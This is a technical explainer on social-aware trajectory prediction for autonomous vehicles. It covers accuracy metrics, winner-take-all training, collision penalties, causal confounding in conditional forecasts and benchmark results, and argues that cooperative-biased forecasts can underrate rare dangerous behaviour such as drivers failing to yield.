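# Social-aware trajectory prediction and the accident risk it leaves

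## How self-driving cars predict what others will do

Trajectory prediction forecasts where nearby road users will be over the next few seconds. A self-driving car depends on it because braking and steering take time, and a gap that is open now may close before the car reaches it. The self-driving car is called the ego vehicle, and every other road user, whether car, cyclist or pedestrian, is called an agent. Robots that move among people on foot face the same task, and much of the early work dealt only with pedestrians.

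Road users react to each other, so predicting what one will do usually requires taking the others into account. This is called social-aware, or social-compatible, prediction. Models that do it mostly predict that people will make room for one another and nobody will crash, which matches ordinary traffic well. Researchers disagree about how useful these predictions are to a self-driving car on the rare occasions when someone does not make room.

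### From tracked positions to a plan

A car is coming down an on-ramp, almost level with another car (the lead car) in the lane it wants to enter. The self-driving car (the ego vehicle) is following the lead car. The merging car may enter the lane ahead of the lead car or wait and enter behind it.

The self-driving car's perception software turns camera, radar and laser readings into tracks, which list each agent's position, heading and speed several times a second. The predictor takes these tracks together with a map of lanes, crosswalks and signals. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large public collection of such recordings from six American cities. The tracks have ten readings a second, and a model must use about one second of past motion to forecast the next eight. That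 second of data can show that a car is drifting towards a lane line and how fast it is moving, but not whether its driver has looked in the mirror.

The forecasts then go to the planner, the software that chooses the ego vehicle's own movement. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, 2026) describes the usual design, in which predicted motions constrain the planner and it looks for a path that stays clear of them. The ego vehicle slows down if the forecast shows the merging car pulling in and the lead car braking, and holds its speed if the forecast shows the merging car waiting. A movement missing from the forecast does not constrain the plan. This report uses "residual risk" to mean the accident risk that remains because the planner acts on predictions that omit or underrate dangerous behaviour.

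Some companies and researchers instead train a single network to go from sensor readings straight to a planned path, though Yao notes that the competitive networks typically keep motion prediction as an explicit intermediate task. Prediction also depends on planning, because what the self-driving car does changes what others do. A system that predicts first and then plans, without accounting for this effect, tends to drive too cautiously.

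### Modes and probabilities

Going in ahead and waiting are two modes of the merging scene, meaning distinct ways it may unfold from the same past. A model with a single output handles this badly. Training data contain only one recorded future per scene, and according to Yao, models that learn to reproduce it by regression often predict only the average or the most likely path. The average of going in and waiting would leave the merging car straddling the lane line, where hardly any driver intends to stay.

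Developers therefore have their models output several trajectories, each with a probability. Entrants in Waymo's public prediction challenge submit six per agent, according to *MotionLM* (2023), a paper on one such model. For the merging car, a model might assign 60% to going in, 30% to waiting, and the rest to variations in speed. A planner can then weigh a likely, harmless trajectory against an unlikely, harmful one, if the harmful one is among the six and has a sensible probability.

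### Measuring accuracy

Most accuracy measures compare predicted positions with the recording. Write $\hat z_{t,j}$ for the position at time step $t$ in the $j$-th predicted trajectory, $z_t$ for the recorded position, and $T$ for the number of future steps. The average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE) are

$$\mathrm{ADE}_j=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat z_{t,j}-z_t\rVert ,\qquad \mathrm{FDE}_j=\lVert \hat z_{T,j}-z_T\rVert .$$

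When a model outputs $k$ trajectories, the usual score is the best-of-k error, which counts only the closest:

$$\mathrm{minADE}_k=\min_{j\le k}\mathrm{ADE}_j,\qquad \mathrm{minFDE}_k=\min_{j\le k}\mathrm{FDE}_j .$$

The miss rate is the share of agents for which no predicted trajectory comes close enough. With $N$ agents and a distance threshold $d$,

$$\mathrm{MR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\Big[\min_{j\le k}\mathrm{FDE}_{i,j}>d\Big].$$

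Argoverse 2, another widely used dataset, sets $d$ at 2 metres. Waymo has separate thresholds for errors along and across the direction of travel, and both increase, within limits, with speed and with how far ahead in time the prediction is. The collision miss rate is the share of real or simulated collisions for which no predicted trajectory contains a collision, so it is a different quantity from the miss rate.

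Suppose a model predicts two trajectories for the merging car, with positions at one, two and three seconds, and the recording shows the car going in ahead. In trajectory A it goes in, and the predicted positions are off by 1, 2 and 3 metres, so ADE is 2 metres and FDE is 3. In trajectory B it waits, and the errors are 2, 6 and 13 metres, so ADE is 7 and FDE is 13. The best-of-two ADE is therefore 2 metres and the best-of-two FDE is 3, which still counts as a miss because it exceeds the 2-metre threshold.

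These scores would be the same if the model had given trajectory A a probability of one in a hundred. Ettinger and colleagues showed that minADE improves artificially as a model outputs more trajectories, and proposed another score, mean average precision, that penalises confident errors. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab object that picking the best trajectory requires knowledge of the future, which a moving car does not have. In *Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds*, Kothari, Kreiss and Alahi (2020) recommend three outputs for pedestrians instead of the usual twenty, because evenly spread paths drawn without regard to the scene can score well if there are enough of them.

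### One agent at a time, or all together

The predictor also has to forecast the lead car. Marginal prediction gives each agent its own list of trajectories, while joint prediction gives a list of whole futures, each containing one trajectory for every agent. Weng, Hoshino and colleagues (2023) illustrate the difference in *Joint Metrics Matter* with a similar merge, in which the other cars slow down if the merging car pushes in and keep their speed if it waits.

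Now let trajectories A and B belong to two joint futures. In the recording the lead car braked. The average errors might be:

| Predicted future | Merging car | Lead car | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: merging car goes in, lead car holds speed, they collide | 2 m | 6 m | 4 m |
| B: merging car waits, lead car brakes | 7 m | 1 m | 4 m |
| Best trajectory for each car separately | 2 m | 1 m | 1.5 m |

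The marginal score is 1.5 metres, although neither future resembles what happened. The joint score averages each future's error over the agents, then takes the minimum over the futures, which gives 4 metres. On pedestrian data, with twenty futures per scene, Weng and colleagues found that joint errors were often about twice the marginal ones.

The predicted-collision rate measures how often forecasts contain crashes. In the version that averages over all $k$ futures it is

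$$\mathrm{CR}=\frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[\text{agent } i \text{ hits another agent in future } j].$$

In the example, both cars collide in future A and neither does in B, so the rate is 2 out of 4, or 50%. Papers define the rate differently, so their figures are seldom comparable. Kothari and colleagues separate collisions with the neighbours' predicted paths from collisions with their recorded paths. Waymo's overlap rate is based only on the future to which the model assigns the highest confidence. On all of these measures, a lower figure is considered better. Weng and colleagues consider it ideal for every sampled future to be free of collisions, which is reasonable for recordings of pedestrians, who hardly ever run into each other. But correctly forecasting a real accident also worsens the model's score.

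Marginal prediction, which forecasts each car separately, predicts too many collisions. Suppose it gives the merging car a 50% chance of going in and the lead car a 50% chance of holding its speed. Treating these as independent gives a 25% chance of a collision, but the true chance is far lower because drivers watch each other. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of cars. With six possible trajectories per car, two cars have 36 combinations and ten have about 60 million. *A Joint Prediction Method of Multi-Agent to Reduce Collision Rate* (2024) reports that choosing the best trajectory for each car separately does well on distance and poorly on collisions.

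Joint training also reduces distance error when predicting further ahead. Ettinger and colleagues trained the same simple network jointly and marginally, then scored both versions on pairs of interacting vehicles. At three seconds, both had a joint error of 0.65 metres; at eight seconds, the error was 3.81 metres for the joint version and 4.16 for the marginal one. So there are good reasons, apart from a preference for polite traffic, to assign less probability to futures with collisions, though the crash in the merging scene should still have a small probability above zero.

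### From social forces to diffusion models

The idea that people steer around each other entered prediction through physics. In 1995 Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, proposed that a pedestrian moves as if under forces. In simplified form,

$$\frac{d\vec v}{dt}=\frac{1}{\tau}\,(v^0\vec e-\vec v)+\vec F_{\text{repulsion}}+\vec F_{\text{attraction}}+\text{fluctuations}.$$

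The first term returns the walker to a desired speed $v^0$ in a desired direction $\vec e$ within about $\tau$, which was half a second in the published simulations. Repulsion keeps the walker away from walls and other people and fades quickly with distance. Attraction draws the walker towards friends or shop windows. With these terms, simulated crowds formed lanes and took turns at a narrow door, as real crowds do. The fluctuation term partly represented "accidental or deliberate deviations from the usual rules of motion", but the simulations left it out for simplicity, and the simulated pedestrians always kept enough distance. According to Kothari and colleagues, a later method called Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles guarantees safe motion, assuming every agent follows the same avoidance reasoning.

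Social LSTM (2016), by Alahi and colleagues, replaced hand-written forces with a neural network. An LSTM reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary. Social LSTM uses one LSTM for each pedestrian and, at every step, pools the summaries of the neighbours on a grid around that person. It has no explicit rule against collisions. Kothari and colleagues point out that such models train on displacement error and have to learn to avoid collisions implicitly. Social GAN (2018), by Gupta and colleagues, generates many possible paths. It adds a second network that learns to tell generated paths from recorded ones, while the first learns to generate paths that the second classifies as recorded.

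In *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) credit both models with more socially acceptable paths in crowds. The models' gains in accuracy are less clear. The Stanford researchers noticed that Social LSTM clearly beat a plain LSTM in the paper that introduced it but did worse than the same baseline, on average, in the Social GAN paper.

By 2025 and 2026 most leading predictors used the transformer, the architecture behind large language models. Its central operation, attention, computes how much weight each agent's forecast should give to every other agent and to each piece of the map. *MotionLM* generates the future as a series of small movements in half-second steps, so the merging car's predicted movement in one step can affect the lead car's in the next. Diffusion models start from random noise and gradually remove it until a set of trajectories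 is left. Yao's own model generates whole traffic scenes this way. Abdel Madjid and colleagues describe a diffusion model, MotionDiffuser, that designers can steer during sampling with a cost function, such as one that discourages collisions. Other developers add collision penalties during training. Predictors built on language models are newer still. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, survey designs that generate reasoning in words about rules such as yielding to pedestrians at a crosswalk.

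### Three assumptions behind the word "social"

The word "social" covers at least three assumptions about other road users, and a model can contain one without the others.

The mildest assumption is that agents avoid one another. In the merging scene, this rules out a future in which the two cars occupy the same piece of road at the same time, but it doesn't determine which car gives way. The assumption holds as long as at least one driver has noticed the other and has time to react.

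The assumption that agents will yield to the ego vehicle is stronger, because it fixes in advance who gives way. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a courteous driver on the main road who makes room for a merging car. When the ego vehicle is the one merging, its planner needs to expect some courtesy of this kind, or the vehicle may sit at the end of the ramp. The Stanford researchers mention numerous cases of self-driving vehicles that failed to merge or got stuck in intersections. But not every driver is courteous or attentive, and if the ego vehicle pulls out because it predicts that the other car will brake, it creates a conflict that the other driver has to resolve.

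Assuming that agents obey traffic rules makes prediction easier because the model has fewer possible futures to consider. But Abdel Madjid and colleagues warn that drivers sometimes speed, change lanes over solid lines, ignore stop signs and run red lights, and that models must allow for this. The rules also leave much undecided. Wang and colleagues observe that in congested traffic, the law forbids collisions but does not specify how drivers should cooperate or compete to open a gap.

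These assumptions can fail independently. A driver who crosses a solid line to get around a waiting car breaks a rule but still avoids other road users. A driver who keeps their speed on the main road while the ego vehicle tries to merge does not yield, but may be driving entirely legally. A driver looking at a phone may drive both unlawfully and carelessly without meaning to be aggressive. A low predicted-collision rate among other agents therefore reflects how well they avoid each other, but is little evidence of whether they will brake for the ego vehicle or stop at a red light.

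In *Risk-Aware Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Under Safety-Critical Scenarios*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) make the disputed claim that forecasting other agents as "friendlier", meaning less likely to cause an accident, raises accuracy in most traffic but leaves out dangerous movements or underrates their likelihood. As a result, they warn, the planner may have no forecast of the one movement it needed to avoid.

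## Why training for accuracy can favour cooperative futures

Developers train a predictor on many recordings, adjusting it until its forecasts score as well as possible on some measure of accuracy. Whether the predictor then underrates dangerous movements depends on the measure, and simple arithmetic can check the common ones. The traffic numbers in the calculations are hypothetical.

The ego vehicle is now the car on the on-ramp, about to merge into a lane where another car is approaching. The other driver usually brakes to let it in, but keeps going in 5 merges out of 1,000.

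### Where a spare output goes

Suppose a predictor has a handful of outputs and all but one already cover ordinary braking. Placing the last one on the path of the car that keeps going, 20 metres from the nearest other output, removes a 20-metre error in 5 merges:

$$\frac{5}{1000}\times 20\text{ m}=0.1\text{ m on average.}$$

Alternatively, the spare output could separate drivers who brake early from drivers who brake late. If that reduces the error by half a metre in the other 995 merges, it saves

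$$\frac{995}{1000}\times 0.5\text{ m}\approx 0.5\text{ m on average.}$$

Predicting a second kind of braking reduces best-of-k error about five times as much as predicting a car that keeps going, so a model that minimises this error predicts two kinds of braking and omits the car that keeps going. It would include that rare path only if more than about 2.4% of drivers failed to yield.

Real hazards can be much rarer than 5 in 1,000. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*, cite a Waymo analysis in which a set of rare scenarios, including dodging an out-of-control motorcycle, made up 0.03% of driving data. At that frequency, the spare output would save 6 millimetres. Xiong and colleagues argue that minimising average displacement error favours frequent, normal behaviour and can hide real collision risks, but they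 present this as a reason to build a separate risk score, not as a measured result.

Many predictors are trained with a winner-take-all method that closely follows the best-of-k error. For each recording, the method finds the output closest to what happened and adjusts only that output's path. *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists the well-known predictors Wayformer, MultiPath++ and MTR among the models trained this way. It shows that the method behaves like K-means, a standard way to sort data into groups around a fixed number of centres.

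Letzelter, Perera and colleagues (2024), in *Winner-takes-all learners are geometry-aware conditional density estimators*, set out where the outputs end up when training minimises squared distance. Let $Y$ be the future and $C_j$ the set of futures that are closer to output $j$ than to any other output. Then

$$\hat z_j=\mathbb E\,[\,Y\mid Y\in C_j\,],$$

which means that each output is the average of the futures nearest to it. If no output covers the car that keeps going, those 5 cases join the nearest group, say 495 late-braking drivers, and move its average by 5/500 × 20 = 0.2 metres. The planner then receives a late-braking trajectory with a probability of 50%. The probability is right for the group as a whole, but no trajectory in the forecast shows a car that doesn't brake.

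Squaring the distances can reverse the result of the first calculation. Wu and colleagues note that models often treat each output as the centre of a bell curve with a fixed spread, and fitting such curves amounts to minimising squared distance. Placing an output on the rare path then reduces the average squared error by 0.005 × 20² = 2 square metres. Using it to separate early from late braking, if that cuts the error from 1 metre to 0.5, reduces the average by about 0.75. Squared distance therefore favours the rare path, provided that training finds it. Only 5 recordings in 1,000 pull an output towards that path, and Letzelter and colleagues mention evidence that winner-take-all training can be sensitive to where the outputs start. The benchmark scores minADE and minFDE use plain distances, so choosing between finished models by those scores still favours separating early from late braking.

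The calculation also assumes that all 1,000 merges look the same beforehand. Suppose that 3 of the 5 drivers who keep going are visibly speeding up in the last second before the forecast, as are 7 of the 995 who later brake. Among these ten cars, 30% fail to yield. An output on the dangerous path reduces their average error by 0.3 × 20 = 6 metres, so any sensibly trained model will include one. Only two of the other 990 cars fail to yield. The theory predicts that the model will omit the dangerous path for drivers like these two, whose past movement gives no warning.

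### Many outputs, cut down to a few

As the number of outputs grows, dividing braking more and more finely saves less each time, and eventually the rare path is worth an output. Thiede and Brahma (2019), in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, went further. They studied models that draw $N$ random trajectories and train on the error of the closest, and gave a proof that for large $N$ the best such model does not reproduce the true distribution of futures. It approximately learns the square root:

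$$P_{\text{learned}}(x)\approx\frac{\sqrt{P_{\text{true}}(x)}}{C},$$

where $C$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking square roots raises small probabilities relative to large ones. If the braking and non-braking paths are equally spread out, a true frequency of 0.5% becomes about 6.6%. Best-of-k training would then make forecasts more pessimistic than real traffic, which is the opposite of the critics' complaint.

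The proof assumes a large $N$, and six outputs may be too few for it to apply. Thiede and Brahma point out that a model with a single draw probably learns the average future. They checked the square root on a one-dimensional bell curve with 256 draws, and it held to within the precision of their search. A trajectory has two coordinates at every time step, so the exact exponent may differ.

According to Wu and colleagues, large models such as MTR, MultiPath++ and Wayformer start with 64 trajectories and then reduce them to five or six, partly because a planner has to work in real time and every extra trajectory adds computation. A model can therefore predict a rare path but drop it before it reaches the planner.

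The simplest way to shorten the list is to keep the five most probable trajectories. If 63 outputs share the braking cases equally, each has a probability of about 1.6%. The output for the car that keeps going has a probability of 0.5%, so this method drops it, and the five kept have a combined probability of only 8%. Another method skips any trajectory that ends too close to one already chosen. This makes an unusual path more likely to be kept, but braking paths that end a few metres apart can still fill the list.

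A third method merges neighbouring trajectories into a weighted average. If it merges the non-braking path, which has a probability of 0.5%, with a braking path at 10%, the result lies about 1 metre from the braking path and 19 metres from the non-braking one. Wu and colleagues tested merging with Wayformer on Waymo's data. Compared with keeping the five most probable trajectories, merging reduced the average best-of-five final error from 11.0 to 5.0 metres but raised the miss rate from 69.5% to 75.7%. The test did not single out dangerous movements.

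When developers know how many trajectories they need, Wu and colleagues advise training a model with exactly that many outputs, because this usually gives the lowest errors. But as in the first calculation, a few outputs then have to cover everything, so including a rare path can mean giving up small improvements on common ones.

Keeping every unlikely path would also cause problems. In *DiPA* (2022), a paper on a predictor for interactive driving, Knittel, Hawasly and colleagues observe that a model can fill its spare outputs with unrealistic trajectories without worsening its best-of-k score. A planner that acts on these trajectories may brake hard for a collision that was never likely. Scores based on probability tend to pull forecasts towards the average instead, because they penalise a wrong guess between two distinct modes heavily. Knittel and colleagues train on a compromise, in which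 half the weight of each recording goes to the closest output and the other half is divided among all outputs according to how well each fits the recording.

### Probabilities and collision penalties

Developers can also score the stated probability directly. Let $p=0.005$ be the true frequency of cars that keep going and $q$ the probability that the model gives them. The average logarithmic loss is

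$$L(q)=-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q).$$

The expected logarithmic loss is lowest at $q=p$, where its slope, $-p/q+(1-p)/(1-q)$, is zero. A model trained on this loss does best by giving the rare mode its true frequency, so training for accuracy does not in itself make the model underestimate that mode. Letzelter and colleagues derive a similar result for winner-take-all models, which ideally give each group of futures its true probability if training also scores the outputs' probabilities with a logarithmic loss. Thiede and Brahma recommend reporting log-likelihood (the logarithmic loss with its sign reversed) alongside best-of-k error.

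In practice, the penalty for underestimating the chance that a driver won't yield is small. Halving the predicted probability from 0.5% to 0.25% raises the average loss by only about 0.001. If the model can't improve one prediction without worsening the other, a slight improvement in predicting ordinary braking can outweigh that increase. Small samples make the problem worse. At a true rate of 0.5%, there is a 37% chance that every driver yields in 200 recorded merges, and a model fitted only to those recordings would have no examples of a driver failing to yield.

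Full likelihood training is also hard to carry out. Wu and colleagues explain that it often causes mode collapse, in which all of a model's outputs become nearly identical, and that developers adopted winner-take-all training largely to avoid this.

Adding a penalty for predicted collisions changes the target itself. Suppose that the car that keeps going would hit the merging ego vehicle, and that training charges the model $\lambda$ for each collision it predicts. The model predicts one with probability $q$, so the average charge is $\lambda q$, and training minimises

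$$-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q)+\lambda q .$$

Setting the slope to zero gives

$$q=\frac{(1+\lambda)-\sqrt{(1+\lambda)^2-4\lambda p}}{2\lambda}\approx\frac{p}{1+\lambda}$$

for small $p$. A penalty of 1 halves the probability of the collision, and a penalty of 9 reduces it to a tenth. More data won't correct this, because the reduced probability is now the best possible answer.

The planner now chooses between waiting, which carries a penalty of 1 for the delay, and going, which carries a penalty of 300 if the cars collide. We assume that waiting lets the other car pass and leaves the lane free.

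| Penalty $\lambda$ | Predicted probability $q$ | Expected crash cost of going | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0050 | 1.50 | Wait |
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.75 | Go |
| 9 | 0.0005 | 0.15 | Go |

The true expected loss from going is 1.50 in every row. Over 1,000 merges, a planner that waits loses 1,000 to delay, while one that goes avoids the delay but loses 1,500 to five crashes. Any penalty above 0.5 changes the decision.

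Developers who use penalties can reasonably reply that with a higher crash cost, 10,000 instead of 300, the planner still waits when $\lambda$ is 9. A penalty may also offset the exaggerated collision risk in marginal forecasts. If a model would otherwise have predicted 1%, a penalty of 1 lowers that to roughly the true 0.5%. So the calculation doesn't rule out penalties, but someone has to check the resulting probabilities against real frequencies. The predicted-collision rate can't serve as that check, because it falls whether the penalty corrects the probability or makes it too low. Penalties in real models also act on predicted positions rather than on a single stated probability, so their effect has to be tested by experiment.

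### Metres and harm

Displacement error and crash cost diverge even without a penalty. A planner that weighs its options by expected cost chooses the action $a$ that minimises

$$\sum_y q(y)\,C(a,y),$$

where $y$ runs through the predicted futures and $C(a,y)$ is the cost of taking action $a$ if $y$ happens. Frequency and harm both count in this sum. In average displacement error, frequency counts along with distance in metres, and harm does not appear. Placing a car 2 metres too far along an empty road rarely matters. Placing it 2 metres too far to the side can put it in the next lane when it is really in the ego vehicle's own.

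Omitting a future is worse than underestimating its probability. A planner can compensate for a $q(y)$ that is too low by raising the crash penalty, but if $y$ is missing, its probability in the sum is zero and raising the penalty has no effect.

In their survey of social interaction in driving, Wang and colleagues ask whether a more accurate prediction model is always better. They point out that early work improved performance a great deal with little effort, while recent models take a lot of effort to improve it by less than 3%, and that human drivers interact well without forecasting as precisely as a machine. They would rather researchers identify which aspects of behaviour matter most for a successful interaction. In the merging example, whether the other car will brake at all matters much more than exactly when it brakes.

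### What the recorded drivers could see

Some predictors also take the ego vehicle's plan as an input. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) describes one such model and phrases the planner's question as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" A good answer would spare the ego vehicle needless caution, but the model learns from recordings of human drivers, who chose when to go and mostly went when it was safe.

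Suppose that in 1,000 recorded merges, 600 of the drivers on the main road were willing to make room and 400 were not. The merging drivers could usually tell which was which. They went ahead of 570 willing drivers and 6 unwilling ones, so in 99% of the merges where someone went, the other driver yielded. A planner that reads this as the effect of going will go every time. It then meets unwilling drivers in 40% of merges, and even if a quarter of them brake when the ego vehicle pushes in, only 70% of drivers yield overall. In the notation of causal inference,

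$$P(\text{yield}\mid\text{go})=0.99,\qquad P(\text{yield}\mid do(\text{go}))=0.70 .$$

How often the other driver yields when a driver has chosen to go can differ from how often they yield when something outside the situation, such as a planner, decides to go regardless. The other driver's willingness to yield is a confounder because it affects both the decision to go and the outcome.

A model can account for a driver's unwillingness to cooperate if it is visible in the tracks before the forecast starts. *Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) identifies a problem that remains even then. A recorded driver who keeps accelerating in the third second may do so because the other car slowed down in the first. A model that receives the driver's whole plan at once can infer from the later acceleration that the other car slowed down earlier. Its forecast therefore describes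 how people would behave if they knew the plan in advance.

Tang and colleagues demonstrated this with two simulated cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths crossed. The human-driven car was travelling at 8 metres per second and the robot car at 5, so the human-driven car had the right of way under the simulation's rules. The robot car's plan was to accelerate hard to 10 metres per second. In the conditional forecast, the human driver always yielded and the cars never collided. When Tang and colleagues simulated the plan, the human driver sometimes did not yield, and when they did, they often braked much later than forecast.

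Tang and colleagues also examined Trajectron++, a real prediction model, on nuScenes, a public driving dataset. They divided the ego vehicle's six-second future into three parts and measured how much each contributed to forecasts of other agents in the first two seconds. If the model represented cause and effect correctly, the second and third parts would contribute nothing. Each of these later parts reduced the final displacement error by about 1.1 centimetres, compared with 3.3 for the first part. After they blocked the input channel responsible, the later parts' contributions fell to practically zero.

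Log-likelihood does not solve this problem. The original Trajectron++ scored 13.4% better on log-likelihood than a model that was not given the plan, and the corrected version scored only 4.8% better, although their displacement errors were almost equal. The original model is more accurate on recordings because it uses information that other drivers will not have. Tang and colleagues therefore want benchmarks to test for this leak before comparing accuracy. They concede that its consequences are difficult to measure without letting a vehicle act on the forecasts, and that even then they would appear only in the small share of scenes with close interaction. A difference of a centimetre in average error is little help in judging how a model performs in those scenes.

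### Robots that expect no cooperation

A planner can avoid all these errors by assuming that nobody will make room, but then it may not be able to move. Trautman and Krause (2010) studied this "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once the environment is complex enough, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

One cause is that uncertainty about people's positions grows with time. A pedestrian who might accelerate at 1 metre per second squared in any direction could be 4.5 metres from the expected position after three seconds. In a crowd, the areas people might occupy soon cover the whole floor. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that predicting each person more precisely does not solve the problem. Even if the robot knew exactly where everyone would walk in its absence, it would predict no gap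 between two people walking towards it shoulder to shoulder, although in reality they would move apart. People get through crowds by adjusting to each other, and a forecast that leaves this out makes passable routes look blocked.

Trautman built a model that forecasts the robot and the people together, so that their predicted paths bend around one another, and the robot follows its own part of the forecast. He tested this model and other planners in a total of 488 runs in a busy dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the best cooperative version did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that expected no cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. In one run, a robot that anticipated no interaction drove into a wall while trying to get out of the way.

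These results show that more pessimistic forecasts are not always safer, contrary to the simplest reading of the worked examples. But they come from a slow robot among people on foot, where misjudging someone's willingness to move usually does little harm, while the same mistake at motorway speed can kill. The dining-hall experiment also compared expecting cooperation with expecting none, whereas critics of friendly forecasts mostly want a forecast in between, in which the car usually brakes but has a small, realistic probability of not braking.

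A planner can use realistic probabilities without freezing the ego vehicle. The planner in the table waited because it assumed the lane would be free afterwards. If another car follows with the same 0.5% chance of not yielding, waiting and then going has an expected cost of 1 + 1.50 = 2.50, compared with 1.50 for going at once. Waiting is better only if the risk at the next gap is below about 0.17%. A planner that accounts for the risk at later gaps will sometimes accept a known risk, while one that compares only the present gap with a single unit of delay may wait on the ramp indefinitely.

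### Why the size of the effect is unknown

The direction of each error follows from the loss or from how the recordings came about, but its size depends on quantities that theory doesn't determine. These include how often drivers fail to yield when nothing in their earlier movement signalled it, how many predicted trajectories the planner receives, how strong a collision penalty is when applied to positions, and how much weight the planner gives a crash.

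The planner's ability to revise its decision may matter most. Self-driving systems replan as new readings arrive, so an ego vehicle that has started to merge may detect that the other car isn't braking and pull back. If it avoids four out of five crashes this way, the expected crash cost of going in the example falls from 1.50 to 0.30. Going then has the lower expected cost even at the true probability, so the penalty no longer changes the decision. If the vehicle detects the problem too late to avoid any of the crashes, the penalty still causes five crashes in 1,000 merges.

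## Benchmark results for collision-avoiding predictions

Developers have built collision avoidance into predictors in several ways, and most report lower distance errors, fewer predicted collisions, or both. They measured nearly all of these gains on recordings of ordinary traffic and crowds, where collisions are rare.

### Training against collisions

The most direct method adds a penalty to the training loss whenever predicted paths come too close. Moder and Pauli (2021), in *CoLoss-GAN*, combined a collision penalty with a generative adversarial network (GAN), the two-network design behind Social GAN. A more recent crowd model, in *Simulation of collision avoidance behavior in crowd movement by data-driven approach* (2026), sets the penalty for a pair of pedestrians at

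$$\max(0,\;2r-d_{\min}),$$

where $r$ is a pedestrian's radius and $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance that the model expects between the two. If $r$ is 0.25 metres and the model expects their centres to pass 0.3 metres apart, the penalty is 0.2. At half a metre or more it is zero. The model assumes that a pedestrian controls only their own sidestep and can't anticipate the other person's.

*Social LSTM with Dynamic Occupancy Modeling for Realistic Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2025) reports that, on five crowd datasets of varying density, a penalty of this kind reduced the predicted-collision rate by up to 31% compared with a baseline model, and reduced ADE by 5% and FDE by 6% on average. It makes sense that collisions and displacement errors would fall together, because if a forecast has two people walking through each other and the real people walked around each other, at least one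 predicted path is wrong.

Liu, Yan and Alahi (2020) noted in *Social NCE* that a collision penalty works only when the model predicts a collision during training, so it stops having any effect once the model fits its training data well. They also noted that the recordings contain only safe behaviour, which gives a model no examples of what to avoid. They therefore created artificial examples of unsafe behaviour.

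The method takes a moment up to 1.6 seconds into the recorded future. The position where a person really was at that moment is the positive example. Around each neighbour's position at the same moment, the method places eight points 0.2 metres away. These are the negative examples, places where the person would have bumped into the neighbour or come uncomfortably close. A scene with five people gives 32 of them. The model turns the person's past into a short list of numbers, $q$, and each candidate position into another list, $k$. Training then minimises

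$$L=-\log\frac{\exp(q\cdot k^{+}/\tau)}{\sum_{n=0}^{N}\exp(q\cdot k_n/\tau)},$$

where $k^{+}$ stands for the real position, the sum covers that position and the $N$ negative ones, and $\tau$ is a constant, set at 0.1. The loss is small when $q$ is much more similar to the real position than to any of the colliding ones. Developers add it to the ordinary accuracy loss. Liu and colleagues tried it on four existing models:

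| Model and test recordings | Final error, before and after | Predicted-collision rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Social-STGCNN, ETH and UCY pedestrians | 0.765 m, 0.756 m | 4.70%, 2.96% |
| Trajectron++, ETH and UCY pedestrians | 0.403 m, 0.398 m | 1.37%, 0.93% |
| Social LSTM, Trajnet++ pedestrians | 1.14 m, 1.14 m | 6.44%, 5.31% |
| Directional-LSTM, Trajnet++ pedestrians | 1.22 m, 1.22 m | 5.49%, 4.59% |

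Collision rates fell by 16% to 37%, while accuracy hardly changed. The paper reports a larger reduction of 45.7% for Trajectron++, but this is the average of five percentage reductions, including a 100% reduction on one dataset, where the rate fell from 1.16% to zero. The average collision rate for Trajectron++ fell by 32%.

Liu and colleagues suspect that accuracy stayed the same because their method shifts paths slightly without changing their overall shape. If so, the improvement is fairly harmless, because moving two predicted pedestrians apart so that their shoulders don't touch is very different from leaving out the possibility that a driver fails to brake.

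The same training also reduced collisions for a simulated robot that learned by imitation to steer through five pedestrians, from 11.1% of tests to 3.4%. Negative examples at random positions raised the rate to 18.6%, so their placement matters. But a robot controls its own path and should always avoid a collision, whereas a forecast of someone else's path should include a collision if one is likely.

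A GAN can also correct its forecasts after training. In *Safety-compliant Generative Adversarial Networks for Human Trajectory Forecasting* (2022), Kothari and Alahi object that earlier networks reduced distance errors but still produced many collisions. They keep the discriminator, the network trained to distinguish generated paths from recorded ones, and use it at test time to refine predicted paths that collide. It was trained on recordings of people who avoided each other, so it tends to classify a colliding path as artificial, and would probably do the same with an accurate forecast of a real collision.

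### Predicting who goes first

In road traffic, developers have mostly reduced collisions between predicted paths by forecasting interacting agents jointly. In *M2I* (2022), Sun, Huang and colleagues split the problem into predicting who goes first and then how the other agent reacts. They rejected the simpler solution of forecasting each car separately and deleting the combinations that collide, because the remaining combinations can still be unrealistic. For example, a driver turning left may slow down to keep a safe distance from another car, which a separate forecast would not include.

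To train M2I, Sun and colleagues take the recorded paths of two agents and find where they come closest. The agent that reaches this place first "passes" and the other "yields". If the paths never come close, the two have no relation. A network learns to predict the relation from the past second of movement. A second network forecasts the agent that passes, called the influencer, as though nobody else were there. A third forecasts the one that yields, the reactor, once for each possible path of the influencer. With $X$ for the past and the map, and $Y_I$ and $Y_R$ for the two futures,

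$$P(Y_I,Y_R\mid X)\approx P(Y_I\mid X)\,P(Y_R\mid X,Y_I).$$

M2I multiplies the probabilities and keeps the six most likely pairs of trajectories.

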